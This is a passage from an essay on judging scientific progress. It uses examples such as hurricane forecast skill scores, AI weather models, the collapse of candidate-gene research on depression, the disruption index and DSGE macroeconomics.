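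Critics have argued that CLIPER5 measures a storm's difficulty poorly and that the center should use a consensus of several models instead. The center bases its reply on an unpublished study of 1990–2009, in which CLIPER5's errors accounted for 67 percent of the year-to-year variance in official errors at 24 hours, but only 23 percent at five days. The critics therefore seem to have a point about the longer forecasts. The choice of baseline also depends on the question, since CLIPER5 is suited to testing whether forecasters know anything useful about the atmosphere, and a consensus to testing whether they add anything to what the models already provide.

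A new method can look like progress simply because it was compared with a weak baseline. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports a preliminary finding that the main American global model, the GFS, had its largest five-day track errors in 20 years in 2025. A developer who compared a new model only with the GFS that year would have easily shown an improvement. Researchers should compare a new method with the best alternative that is easy to run, such as a consensus of older weather models or, in interpretability, a simple classifier.

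### Calculating the score

For forecasts of a quantity, such as temperature, the usual score starts from the mean squared error (MSE). One squares each miss and takes the average. The skill score is then

skill = 1 − MSE(forecast) / MSE(baseline)

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Researchers often report the square root of the MSE because it is in the same units as the quantity being forecast. Suppose this root-mean-square error is 1.8 degrees for the forecast and 2.0 for the baseline. The skill is then 1 − 1.8²/2.0² = 1 − 3.24/4.00 = 0.19. The hurricane center doesn't square its errors, so its formula would give 10 percent for the same two numbers. An appraiser comparing skill across fields should check which formula each one uses.

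The standard measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days at some place and time of year, and it rained on three of the last ten days. One forecaster gave an 80 percent chance of rain on four days, including the three wet ones, and 10 percent on the other six. A bolder forecaster gave 100 percent on the same four days and 0 percent on the rest.

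| Forecast | Brier score | Skill against "always 30 percent" |
|---|---|---|
| always 30 percent | 0.210 | 0 |
| 80 percent on four days, 10 percent on six | 0.082 | 0.61 |
| 100 percent on four days, 0 percent on six | 0.100 | 0.52 |
| always 50 percent | 0.250 | −0.19 |

The bolder forecaster was closer on nine days out of ten but scored worse overall, because the one confident mistake carried a large penalty. Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe, so they gain nothing from exaggerating or hedging.

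Different scores can favor different models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models on tropical cyclones, such as hurricanes, using an extension of the Brier score to quantities such as wind speed. Around the storms, GenCast beat FourCastNet 3 on this score but underestimated the strongest winds by more. An appraiser who chooses the score after seeing the results can often choose which model wins.

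### Luck and hindsight

A better score may still be luck. Chalumeau and colleagues compared FGN, the design behind DeepMind's hurricane model, with the leading physics-based system on 41 storms in 2025. FGN put more probability near the storm's true position for about 90 percent of them, or about 37. If the two were equally good, each storm would be like a coin toss, and FGN would win at least 37 of the 41 about once in 20 million tries. FGN also beat GenCast, but on only 25 of the storms (61 percent). Luck alone would give FGN at least that many wins about one time in ten, so this result is much less convincing.

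This calculation counts storms rather than individual forecasts because forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to go wrong together.

Revised data can introduce hindsight into a score. After each season, the center revises its record of where the storms were and how they moved. CLIPER5, the baseline, makes substantially smaller errors if it starts from the revised record, which no forecaster had at the time. Cangialosi and colleagues therefore ran CLIPER5 on the data available when each forecast went out. The problem is worse for economic forecasts, since statistical agencies may revise a growth figure for years.

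It can also enter through the choice of test period. *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset* (2025) presents an AI model's forecasts for 1979 to 2024 and finds that their short-range accuracy was stable across the decades. But the model's developers had trained it on the years up to 2019, so most of the forecasts were for weather in its training data. Chalumeau and colleagues chose test years that came after each model's training period. This protects only the first test, because if developers adjust a model whenever it does badly on the test years, those years gradually become training data, and only new weather can provide a fair test.

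### A day per decade

At the start of the twentieth century, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed that one could forecast the weather by starting from its observed state and solving the equations of physics. This idea became the hard core of numerical weather prediction. The program's positive heuristic, like Newton's, was to start with a simplified model and make it more realistic. Researchers ran simplified equations for the largest movements of air on a computer in 1950, and moved to the full equations when supercomputers became available in the 1970s.

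Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) report in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* that weather forecasts for three to ten days ahead gained about one day of useful range per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. Their measure uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five kilometers up. They subtracted the normal height from both the forecast height and the observed height, then calculated the correlation between the two differences. They considered a correlation above 60 percent useful and one above 80 percent highly accurate.

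For five-day forecasts, this correlation rose from just over 70 percent in the mid-1990s to over 90 percent in 2015. *Inductive biases in deep learning models for weather prediction* (2023) describes these percentages as improvements over a baseline, but they are correlations. If forecasts vary as much as the real weather and have no overall bias, a correlation of r corresponds to a skill score of 2r − 1 against climatology. Under these conditions, skill roughly doubled, from about 0.4 to 0.8.

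Bauer and colleagues credit three lines of work. Researchers found better ways to represent processes too small for the model's grid, such as clouds. They began running each forecast many times from slightly different starting points, as an "ensemble", to estimate its uncertainty. They also got better at estimating the current state of the atmosphere, partly with a method that searches for the starting state that best fits observations spread over several hours. That method took more than ten years to develop before the European weather center (ECMWF) adopted it in 1997, and a funder who wanted results within five years would probably have canceled it. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere, which is mostly ocean and has few weather stations, had long been worse than those for the north, but they caught up after 1999, when forecasters learned to make full use of satellite data.

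Computers mattered too, though it is hard to say how much. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) finds that the average error of American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, and that computing power accounts for 73 to 94 percent of the variation in performance. But satellites and methods improved over the same decades, so a correlation can't separate their effects from those of computing power. The change in the Southern Hemisphere is better evidence about causes because it appeared where one would expect satellites to help most.

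A long record also makes it easier to judge how much one bad year matters. The GFS did badly in 2025, but the official Atlantic track forecasts that year were better than their five-year average at every range.

### The AI weather models

Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that, on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The company says this gain would have taken about a decade at the previous rate of progress. Forecasts issued before the event are stronger evidence than a developer's test on past storms, and two seasons of such forecasts now exist.

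In 2025 the model slightly outperformed the official Atlantic track forecasts up to three days ahead. It did better in 2026, beating the official track forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific by as much as 30 percent at five days, according to figures through September 6 in Lowry (2026), *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. It was still ahead in mid-October, according to Lowry (2026), *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. It only matched the official forecasts of storm strength.

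Most of the evidence in the 2026 record comes from the Pacific. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports 20 named storms in the eastern Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten in the Atlantic, of which only Isaias became a hurricane.

The official forecast is also an imperfect benchmark. Lowry explains that the center's forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, because people planning an evacuation can't act on a track that jumps around every six hours. DeepMind's track for Hurricane Lowell jumped around at first, though it was the most accurate overall. The official forecasters could also see DeepMind's output, so the comparison is partly between the model and people who were using it.

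The people who score the forecasts are not entirely independent either. James Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures, is a co-author of DeepMind's paper on the model, and so are Cangialosi and Martinez. I worry less about this because the scores come from fixed formulas applied to dated forecasts and involve little judgment. Chalumeau and colleagues, who work mainly at a French research institute and an insurance company, also found that the model had a large advantage for 2025.

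The AI models are less accurate on storm strength. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that the models persistently tend to underestimate it. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model forecast strength less accurately than climatology would have. Lowry reports that a correction introduced in August 2026 cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, but it is not yet known whether it works on new storms.

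### Which program earns the credit

DeepMind's model improves hurricane forecasts without any new theory of the atmosphere. Meteorologists had thought that good forecasts of storm strength required a very fine grid, but this model works with data on a 28-kilometer grid, and Google DeepMind calls it an open question how it does so well. No theory of the atmosphere led anyone to predict this result, so it is a success for a forecasting method and does little to explain hurricanes.

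The physics program still arguably deserves part of the credit. Much of the AI models' training data comes from weather agencies that combine observations with a physical model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere. AI forecasts usually start from an estimate made the same way. Dan Brown, who heads operations at the hurricane center, similarly noted in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that physics-based models provided the baseline on which developers trained the AI models.

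The fairest way to divide credit between the two programs depends on the aim. Machine learning is now the more progressive program for forecasting hurricane tracks, and it deserves credit for the extra day. Physics has lost little as a way of explaining hurricanes, because the AI models' success contradicts none of its central claims. That success does cast doubt on the assumption about fine grids, but this assumption belongs to the protective belt. A funder who cut the physics program because machine learning forecasts better might also damage the data that the machine learning models depend on.

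### Why a good theory can forecast badly

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a conditional prediction is a claim about what would happen if something were different. A method can be good for one and useless for the other. CLIPER5 gives a passable forecast of a storm's track for the next 12 hours, but forecasters can't use it to predict how a warmer ocean would affect the storm, because ocean temperature is not among its inputs.

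The opposite can happen in a chaotic system, where small differences grow quickly. Suppose you take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply the result by 4, and repeat. Starting from 0.3000 and 0.3001, the sequences are at 0.088 and 0.086 after five steps, but at 0.55 and 0.15 after twelve. Someone who knows the rule perfectly but can measure the starting number only to three decimal places can't forecast the twelfth step. They can still correctly predict that if the 4 becomes a 2, the sequence will settle at 0.5 from any starting point between 0 and 1, so at twelve steps only this conditional prediction shows that their theory is right.

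The atmosphere is also predictable only for a limited time. Edward Lorenz founded chaos theory while trying to work out how predictable it is. *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (2020) counts chaos theory, which came out of numerical weather prediction, among the most profound discoveries of the later twentieth century. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for accurate forecasts of high-impact weather, and about a month for large-scale patterns.

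Chaos also makes forecasts hard to improve. Suppose errors double every two days. Halving the error in the starting state then extends the forecast by only two days, and extending it by ten days requires a starting error 32 times smaller. *Pushing the complexity barrier* (2012) estimates that accuracy grows as computing power to the power 0.15 for one-day forecasts and 0.0375 for seven-day forecasts. At those rates, doubling the accuracy takes about 100 times the computing power for a one-day forecast and about 100 million times for a seven-day forecast. Slower gains at long range therefore don't by themselves show that a research program is degenerating.

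One way to check a program that blames chaos for its failures is to have its members estimate the uncertainty of their forecasts. If they give many events a 30 percent chance, about 30 percent of those events should happen. When their ensemble runs agree closely, their errors should be small. Forecasters who are often confident and wrong can't blame the system's unpredictability, because their uncertainty estimates should have accounted for it.

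The other check is to test conditional predictions directly. In February 2014 a six-day forecast for Europe went badly wrong. Bauer and colleagues describe how researchers traced the error to the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When they reran the forecast while keeping conditions in that region close to what actually happened, the error over Europe fell by about half. This was one case in a computer model, but it supports the prediction that better wind measurements over the tropical Pacific will improve forecasts for Europe, which people can test in the real world.

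Some evidence suggests that AI models have also learned physical relationships. DeepMind's training method scores wind and pressure separately, but Chalumeau and colleagues found that strong winds still accompany low pressure in a realistic way in the model's simulated storms, allowing for the winds being too weak. However, a model can reproduce how two things vary together without correctly predicting what happens when someone changes one of them. DeepMind's hurricane record can't show whether its model would predict this correctly, since nobody intervened in any of the storms.

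## Checking whether results accumulate

Most fields produce findings rather than forecasts that anyone can score every day, and a funder can ask whether those findings accumulate. A finding is cumulative if other researchers repeat the study and get about the same answer (replication), and if later work relies on it. Philosophers and sociologists generally expect science to grow this way even though its theories change. *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences* (Newig, Rose and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 761 major breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize discoveries, which concluded that virtually all of them built on earlier knowledge.

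### Replication, shrinking effects and reliance

Replicating a study takes little time and money in some fields, such as interpretability, and a lot of both in others, such as nutrition. A single failed replication is hard to interpret, like any single failed test, so the trend over many studies is more informative. As samples grow, estimates should settle on a nonzero value if the effect is real and on zero if it isn't, and the uncertainty around them should shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

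Even when an effect is real, estimates of it usually shrink at first. Suppose a treatment raises test scores by 0.1 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary), and researchers compare two groups of 50 people. Luck will typically move their estimate by about 0.2 in either direction, and the result will be statistically significant only if the estimate exceeds about 0.39. If journals publish only significant results in favor of the treatment, the first published estimate will be at least about four times the true effect. With 5,000 people in each group, luck typically moves the estimate by only about 0.02, so the estimate will probably be between 0.06 and 0.14. An appraiser should expect early estimates to fall and look at where they level off.

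Citing a result is different from relying on it. One way to test for reliance is to ask whether the later work would have gone wrong if the earlier result were false. ECMWF's forecasts would have suffered if it had adopted an unsound method for estimating the state of the atmosphere. But when a psychologist cites a dubious finding in a paper's introduction, the paper's own results usually don't depend on it.

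It also helps to list the questions a field was asking fifteen years ago and find out what happened to them. Researchers may have answered a question or shown that it rested on a mistake, as Rutherford's school did with the atomic weight of chlorine. They may also have dropped it without resolving it, as psychologists did with the risky shift.

### Laudan's alternative

In 1977 the American philosopher Larry Laudan proposed measuring progress by problems solved. He thought Lakatos paid too little attention to theoretical difficulties, since scientists also make progress when they remove a contradiction from a theory. Laudan distinguished empirical problems, which are things in the world that need explaining, from conceptual problems, which a theory has if it is vague, contradicts itself or conflicts with a well-supported theory in another field. An unsolved empirical problem counts against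 a theory mainly when a rival has solved it, in which case Laudan called it an anomaly.

Laudan would judge a "research tradition", his broader counterpart to Lakatos's program, by adding up the empirical problems it has solved and subtracting its anomalies and conceptual problems, all weighted by importance. A new theory can then be progress even if it loses some of the old one's solutions, as long as the total rises. For example, Descartes's whirling fluid explained why all the planets go round the Sun in the same direction, which Newton's law of gravitation left unexplained. Lakatos's definition of progress, taken strictly, doesn't allow such losses.

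Laudan also separated a program's present standing from its rate of progress. Suppose an established program has solved 40 equally important problems and has 10 anomalies and conceptual problems, for a score of 30, up from 29 ten years ago. A young rival has risen from 1 to 8 over the same period. Laudan would have people accept the established program's theories for now, but he thought it rational to work on the rival because it is improving faster. This distinction is useful to a funder, who is mostly paying for future work. It also gives a more definite reason for leniency toward young programs than Lakatos did.

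Members of a program can inflate their total of solved problems, because Laudan had no precise rule for when one problem becomes two or for how much each should weigh. More seriously, he didn't require a problem to concern anything real. For example, members of the early Royal Society believed sailors' tales of sea serpents and wanted to explain how the animals behaved, and Laudan accepted this as an empirical problem. On his account, a field could score well for years by explaining effects that don't exist, and something like this happened in the genetics of depression.

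### Candidate genes for depression

Twin studies put the heritability of major depression at about 37 percent, meaning that genetic differences account for roughly that share of the variation in people's liability to it. In the 1990s, reading people's DNA was expensive, so researchers picked a few genes that seemed biologically relevant and compared people who carried different variants of them. The most popular of these "candidate genes" was SLC6A4, which affects how nerve cells take up the signaling chemical serotonin. A stretch of DNA that helps control this gene comes in a short and a long version.

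Early studies reported promising associations, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues offered a possible explanation. They reported that stressful events raise the risk of depression more in people who carry the short version of the gene, so studies that did not account for stress might miss its effect. Other researchers looked for different variants in the same genes.

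The literature kept growing. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written in 2013, reports that a search for articles on genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 hits. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, and few groups agreed. By July 2018, the paper by Caspi and colleagues had more than 8,000 citations.

In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested the main claims of this literature at once. They identified 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression, and they registered their main analyses in advance. Their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people, many of them from the UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million volunteers. For 16 of the genes, earlier studies had concentrated on a single variant. Border and colleagues tested whether each of these variants was associated with eight measures of depression,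 such as lifetime diagnosis, current severity and number of episodes, and whether childhood abuse, adult trauma, poverty or other adversity changed its effect.

One of roughly 120 tests of direct effects passed the significance threshold. It was for a variant of the gene COMT, and each copy of the variant lowered the severity of current symptoms by less than 2 percent. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass by chance about one time in three. None of the tests for interactions with adversity passed. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. One of them, DRD2, was associated with depression in one dataset but not in the UK Biobank.

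Border and colleagues used simulations to check an objection from defenders of candidate genes, who had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely to detect the genes' effects. Even if coin tosses had decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma, their study would almost certainly have found effects large enough for a typical smaller study to detect. In their data, childhood trauma also raised the odds of depression by about two-thirds, so the measures were good enough to detect a well-known risk factor.

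### The approach that replaced it

Researchers don't need a list of favored genes to run a genome-wide association study. They test millions of common variants across the genome and set a very strict significance threshold, because so many tests would otherwise produce many false positives. At first, this method worked no better for depression. *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression* and *Epigenetic Modifications of Major Depressive Disorder* both report that it failed to identify clear genetic causes.

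Genome-wide researchers blamed small samples and collected larger ones. In a later study of 135,458 people with depression and 344,901 without it, the strongest single variant changed the odds of depression by about 4 percent. Researchers need about 34,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, even if they test only that variant. Among 103 reviewed candidate-gene studies of interactions with the environment, published between 2000 and 2009, the median sample was 345 people. According to *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, large genome-wide studies have now linked dozens to hundreds of places in the genome to depression, nearly all with very small effects.

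Border and colleagues gave the newer, genome-wide approach a similar test. Because the effects are so small, they calculated that only two to seven of its 16 strongest results should pass the same threshold in independent data from the UK Biobank, and three did. Researchers using this approach could therefore predict roughly how often their results would replicate.

Candidate-gene research continued for a while anyway. Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression*, searched for studies published up to March 2019.

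### What a funder could have noticed earlier

The review of studies from 2000 to 2009 already showed most of the warning signs. Of the studies that tested for a new interaction between a gene and the environment, 96 percent found a significant result, compared with 27 percent of replication attempts. The failed attempts had larger samples than the successful ones, as one would expect if the effects were shrinking toward zero.

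The direct effects looked similar by 2013. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists five analyses that pooled earlier studies of the short and long versions of the SLC6A4 variant. Their odds ratios ranged from 1.05 to 1.20, where 1 means no effect. The highest came from the smallest analysis, which included about 1,000 people.

The stress hypothesis is harder to judge. Caspi and colleagues changed the protective belt after failed replications, but the change had a new testable consequence, so Lakatos would have called it theoretically progressive. The hypothesis deserved funding in 2003. It then needed confirmation in larger samples, but a preregistered analysis of 38,802 people found none. Meanwhile, defenders appealed to poor measurement and further environmental factors.

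Around 2012, a funder could not have chosen between the two approaches on failure alone, because genome-wide researchers had no definite findings for depression either. But they had a better explanation, because if their samples were too small, larger samples should produce findings, and later they did. Genome-wide studies had also already found many variants for height and type 2 diabetes, so Laudan's rate of progress would have favored them if the funder assessed the method across all traits rather than for depression alone.

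The paper by Caspi and colleagues was cited thousands of times while attempts to replicate its findings failed, so its citation count did not reveal the problem. Researchers who study science have devised more elaborate measures, and policymakers have started to cite the results.

### The disruption index

The most influential of these is the CD index, or disruption index, which Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, applied to 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents. To score a paper, they looked at what other papers cited over the next five years and counted three groups:

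- F papers cite the original paper but none of the works in its reference list.
- B papers cite both the original paper and at least one of those works.
- R papers cite at least one of those works but not the original paper.

The index is (F − B) / (F + B + R). It is 1 if all the later papers counted cite the paper but none of its references, and −1 if they all cite both. If F is 30, B is 10 and R is 60, the score is 20/100 = 0.2. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which contributed to a Nobel Prize, scores −0.22 because it extended an existing theorem.

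Park and colleagues found that between 1945 and 2010 the average disruptiveness score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same while the total number of papers grew enormously.

The best objection is that missing references can inflate scores. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that a software bug had left 972,161 papers with this score out of a chart by Park and colleagues, whose averages still included them. In a comparable database, 97 percent of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues opened 100 such papers and found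 that 93 did cite earlier work. Missing references are more common for older papers, so they make the past look more disruptive. Without the perfect scores, the decline in papers' disruptiveness almost disappeared.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics' result came from problems in their database. About a fifth of the entries they could match were editorials, obituaries, book reviews and other items that normally cite nothing. They also applied the critics' own adjustment to their original data and still found a decline of 0.082. They call this large because it is about the difference between an average paper and a Nobel Prize winner's. But it is much smaller than the original drops of 0.48 and 0.36, although the adjustment also allows for changing citation habits. Such a small difference on a scale from −1 to 1 also suggests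 that the index barely distinguishes Nobel winners' papers from average ones.

Park and colleagues count nearly 100 other studies that report a decline. Those based on citations may use the same faulty records, so the studies that analyze text or markets are better support. *Nature* published the critique and the reply in August 2026. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) concluded that the exchange had not settled the matter. One obstacle is that Park and colleagues were not allowed to share some of their data.

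Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, examined the more basic question of whether the disruption index identifies important new work at all. They tested it and seven variants on 10.7 million papers, some of which had won major honors. For each index, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen honored paper outscores a randomly chosen other paper, which would be 0.5 if the scores were random. The best variant on average was 1D, which compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the results.

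| Honored papers | Disruption index | 1D | Plain citation count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Lasker Awards | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Nobel Prize | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The standard index did slightly worse than a coin toss on average. None of the eight both beat chance in every group and usefully improved accuracy when added to the citation count. The test isn't quite fair, since prizes also go to work that extends existing knowledge, and prize committees can see which papers are famous. It also doesn't show that citation counts are reliable, since they would have ranked the paper by Caspi and colleagues very highly.

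The disruption index is nearly useless for judging a single research program. Researchers in a progressive program build on one another's results and cite them, which lowers their scores. Newig and colleagues argue that a high score may reflect fragmentation, where authors ignore related work or present old ideas as new. Data errors also matter more in a small sample, and *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) warns that the index tends to inflate the scores of papers with very few references. A few dozen bad records could dominate the average for a program with a few hundred papers. If funders rewarded high scores, authors could try to raise theirs by citing less. Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, passes on a similar warning that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

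### Turnover among the most-cited papers

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) asked whether new work can still displace old work. They analyzed about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in ten large fields. Their measures included how unequally citations are distributed, how much the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changes from year to year, and what share of papers ever reach the top 0.1 percent. They argue that researchers in very large fields can't keep up with the number of papers, so they rely on well-known ones.

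ZME Science reports that as electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to more than 100,000, the share of citations going to the most-cited 1 percent of papers rose from around 9 percent to almost 17 percent, while the bottom half's share fell from 44 percent to 20 percent.

However, researchers may keep citing the same famous papers because the results are right and widely used, in which case a stable list is a sign of accumulation. The effect of a field's size is also hard to isolate, because fields grew over the same decades in which search tools and citation habits changed.

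Evans and other colleagues have since extended the idea to computer science. They found that major AI breakthroughs seem to concentrate attention on the winning approach and reduce the variety of ideas for the next discovery, as Popular AI (2026) describes in *Study of 7.2 million papers*. This narrowing doesn't show that the winning approach has stopped improving.

Calculating the turnover among a program's most-cited papers may be a useful starting point. If the same ten papers have topped the list for a decade, the ranking alone doesn't show whether they share a sound method or a popular mistake. The appraiser can then read later studies that cite them and check whether those studies would have failed if the famous results were false.

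### Research productivity

In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used a measure that doesn't depend on citations. They divided the growth rate of something useful, such as crop yields, by the effective number of researchers working to improve it. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sustaining that pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

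The American economy as a whole shows a similar pattern. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, reports that income per person grew about 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 but only about 1.4 percent a year since 2000, although the number of researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s. Ritter points out that *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom and colleagues, mainly showed that growth per researcher had fallen. This may be because discoveries have become harder to make, but it may also be because research institutions have become worse or companies have become slower to turn discoveries into products.

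The measure also depends heavily on treating progress as a percentage. Suppose a plant-breeding team of constant size raises wheat yields from 2 tons per hectare to 3 in one decade, and from 3 to 4 in the next. The team added one ton each time, but the growth rate fell from 50 percent to 33, so its measured productivity dropped by a third. Whether this is a slowdown depends on whether people care about the absolute gain or the percentage gain.

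Research productivity can be informative about a single program if the program's output has a natural unit, such as days of useful weather forecast. It measures how much progress a given amount of research effort produces, and it can fall without the program degenerating. Chipmakers kept fulfilling the forecast known as Moore's law while the research effort behind each doubling grew 18-fold. A funder could reasonably use the measure to compare how much effort further progress would take in two programs that both work. It would not have helped anyone judge candidate-gene research on depression, where the natural unit was the number of genes linked to the disorder, because the published total kept rising even though most of the links were false.

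## Macroeconomics judged by these criteria

Economists began applying Lakatos's criteria to their own field in 1972, when his student Spiro Latsis judged the standard theory of the firm to be degenerating. That theory explains a company's behavior by the market situation it faces. *A Review of Kuhnian and Lakatosian “Explanations” in Economics* (Drakopoulos and Karayiannis, 2005) surveys about twenty authors who followed Latsis. One of them, Rod Cross, studied monetarism, the program that attributes inflation mainly to growth in the money supply. He found that it gained empirical content from 1953 to 1973 and degenerated over the next eight years.

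Economists who applied these criteria often disagreed. E. Roy Weintraub called general equilibrium theory, which studies how all the markets in an economy fit together, empirically progressive. Mark Blaug, the most persistent Lakatosian in economics, found no meaningful empirical progress in it, according to *Two short essays on Mark Blaug's last intellectual battles* (Salanti 2012). Blaug did find progress in the program that John Maynard Keynes founded in the 1930s to explain mass unemployment. D. Wade Hands replied that Keynes had already used many of the "predicted" facts to build his theory.

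Part of the trouble was identifying a program's hard core. Weintraub's hard core for general equilibrium theory included the claims that people have preferences and do the best they can within their constraints. Daniel Hausman objected that some members of rival schools accept parts of this core, while some of the program's own members work with preferences that break its rules. Kevin Hoover argued that another school, the new classical economists, had no fixed core assumptions.

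Hands (1993), in *Popper and Lakatos in Economic Methodology*, concluded that novel predictions were rare in the case studies that used Lakatos's terms properly. He thought this counted against the novelty criterion more than against economics, since economists often want a new explanation of a familiar fact. That is a fair complaint about temporal novelty, but such explanations already count under use-novelty. Hands also warned that strict Popperian rules would rule out nearly all existing economic theory, but that is weak evidence that the theory is good.

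By the time of a 1989 conference on the subject in Capri, most specialists in economic method had a negative view of Lakatos. Their objections are weaker when an appraiser examines the dated forecasts of one fairly narrow program, and macroeconomics has a program that suits this approach.

### From the Lucas critique to DSGE models

In the 1960s, governments relied on large models whose equations economists had fitted to past data. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that these models could not show what a new policy would do, because people's behavior depends on the policy they expect.

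In a simplified version of an example that Lucas used, unemployment is 5 percent minus half the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expect. For years people expect inflation of 2 percent. When inflation happens to be 4 percent, unemployment is 4 percent. An economist who fits a line to these years will conclude that inflation of 6 percent would bring unemployment down to 3 percent. If the government tries this, it may work at first. But once people expect 6 percent inflation, unemployment goes back to 5 percent while inflation stays at 6 percent.

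Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted in the late 1960s that the apparent trade-off would break down in this way. In 1975 the United States had 8.5 percent unemployment and about 9 percent inflation. Oil prices contributed to both, so this was an imperfect test, but the fitted relationship gave no reason to expect high inflation and high unemployment together. Friedman and Phelps's prediction is probably the best novel prediction in modern macroeconomics. Lucas generalized their point after the trade-off had visibly failed. In 1978 he and Thomas Sargent used it in a harsh attack on Keynesian models, which *Lucas and Sargent on Optimization and Equilibrium in Macroeconomics* describes.

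Their remedy was to model the choices behind the data, hoping that people's preferences would stay the same when policy changed. In 1982 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott built a small model economy of this kind, in which changes in technology cause booms and recessions and money plays no part. Later economists put money and slow-moving prices back in. The resulting models are called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. They are dynamic because people plan ahead, stochastic because random shocks hit the economy, and general equilibrium because all markets affect one another.

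One can state the program roughly as follows, though economists would argue about the first line:

- **Hard core:** booms and recessions result from shocks to an economy of households and firms that plan ahead, do the best they can within their constraints, and form expectations consistent with the model.
- **Protective belt:** assumptions about how often prices change, which shocks occur, whether banks matter and whether one typical household can stand in for all of them.
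- **Positive heuristic:** start with an economy where everything adjusts smoothly, then add obstacles one at a time and derive their effects from people's choices.
- **Rivals:** statistical models with little theory, and the older large models in updated form.
- **Aim:** to work out what would happen under a different policy.

### How such a model works

The simplest version with slow-moving prices has three equations. In the first, households spend less when interest rates are high relative to expected inflation. In the second, firms raise prices faster when spending is high or when they expect higher inflation. In the third, the central bank sets interest rates in response to inflation.

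Suppose a shock adds 1 percentage point to inflation for a single quarter, and everyone knows it will be over by the next. For each point of inflation above target, the central bank raises its interest rate by 1.5 points. Each of those points lowers output by 1 percent, and each percent of lost output lowers inflation by 0.2 points. If π is inflation above target and x is the change in output, then

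x = −1.5π and π = 1 + 0.2x

which gives π = 0.77 and x = −1.15. If the bank instead raises its rate by 3 points for each point of inflation, inflation is only 0.63 points above target, but output falls by 1.9 percent. An economist can use the model to compare the two policies without trying either on a real country. If the shock lasts longer, expectations about later quarters also matter, and the computer has to find a path on which what people expect agrees with what the model produces.

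Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published the standard larger version for the United States in 2007. Besides slow-moving prices and wages, it includes consumers who get used to a level of spending and firms that can't quickly change how much they invest (Edge and Gürkaynak, 2010, *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*). Economists needed such features to reproduce how long American booms and slumps last. These additions follow the program's heuristic, but economists chose them to match a known fact, so matching it doesn't count in the model's favor. Smets and Wouters estimated 36 parameters from seven data series, and 17 of them describe the shocks rather than behavior.

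### Exchange rates

The best-known forecasting test in macroeconomics concerns older models than these. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested three leading exchange rate models. They fitted each model to monthly data from March 1973 to November 1976, forecast the dollar's value up to twelve months ahead, then added a month of data and repeated the process until June 1981. Their baseline was the random walk, which forecasts that the exchange rate will stay where it is.

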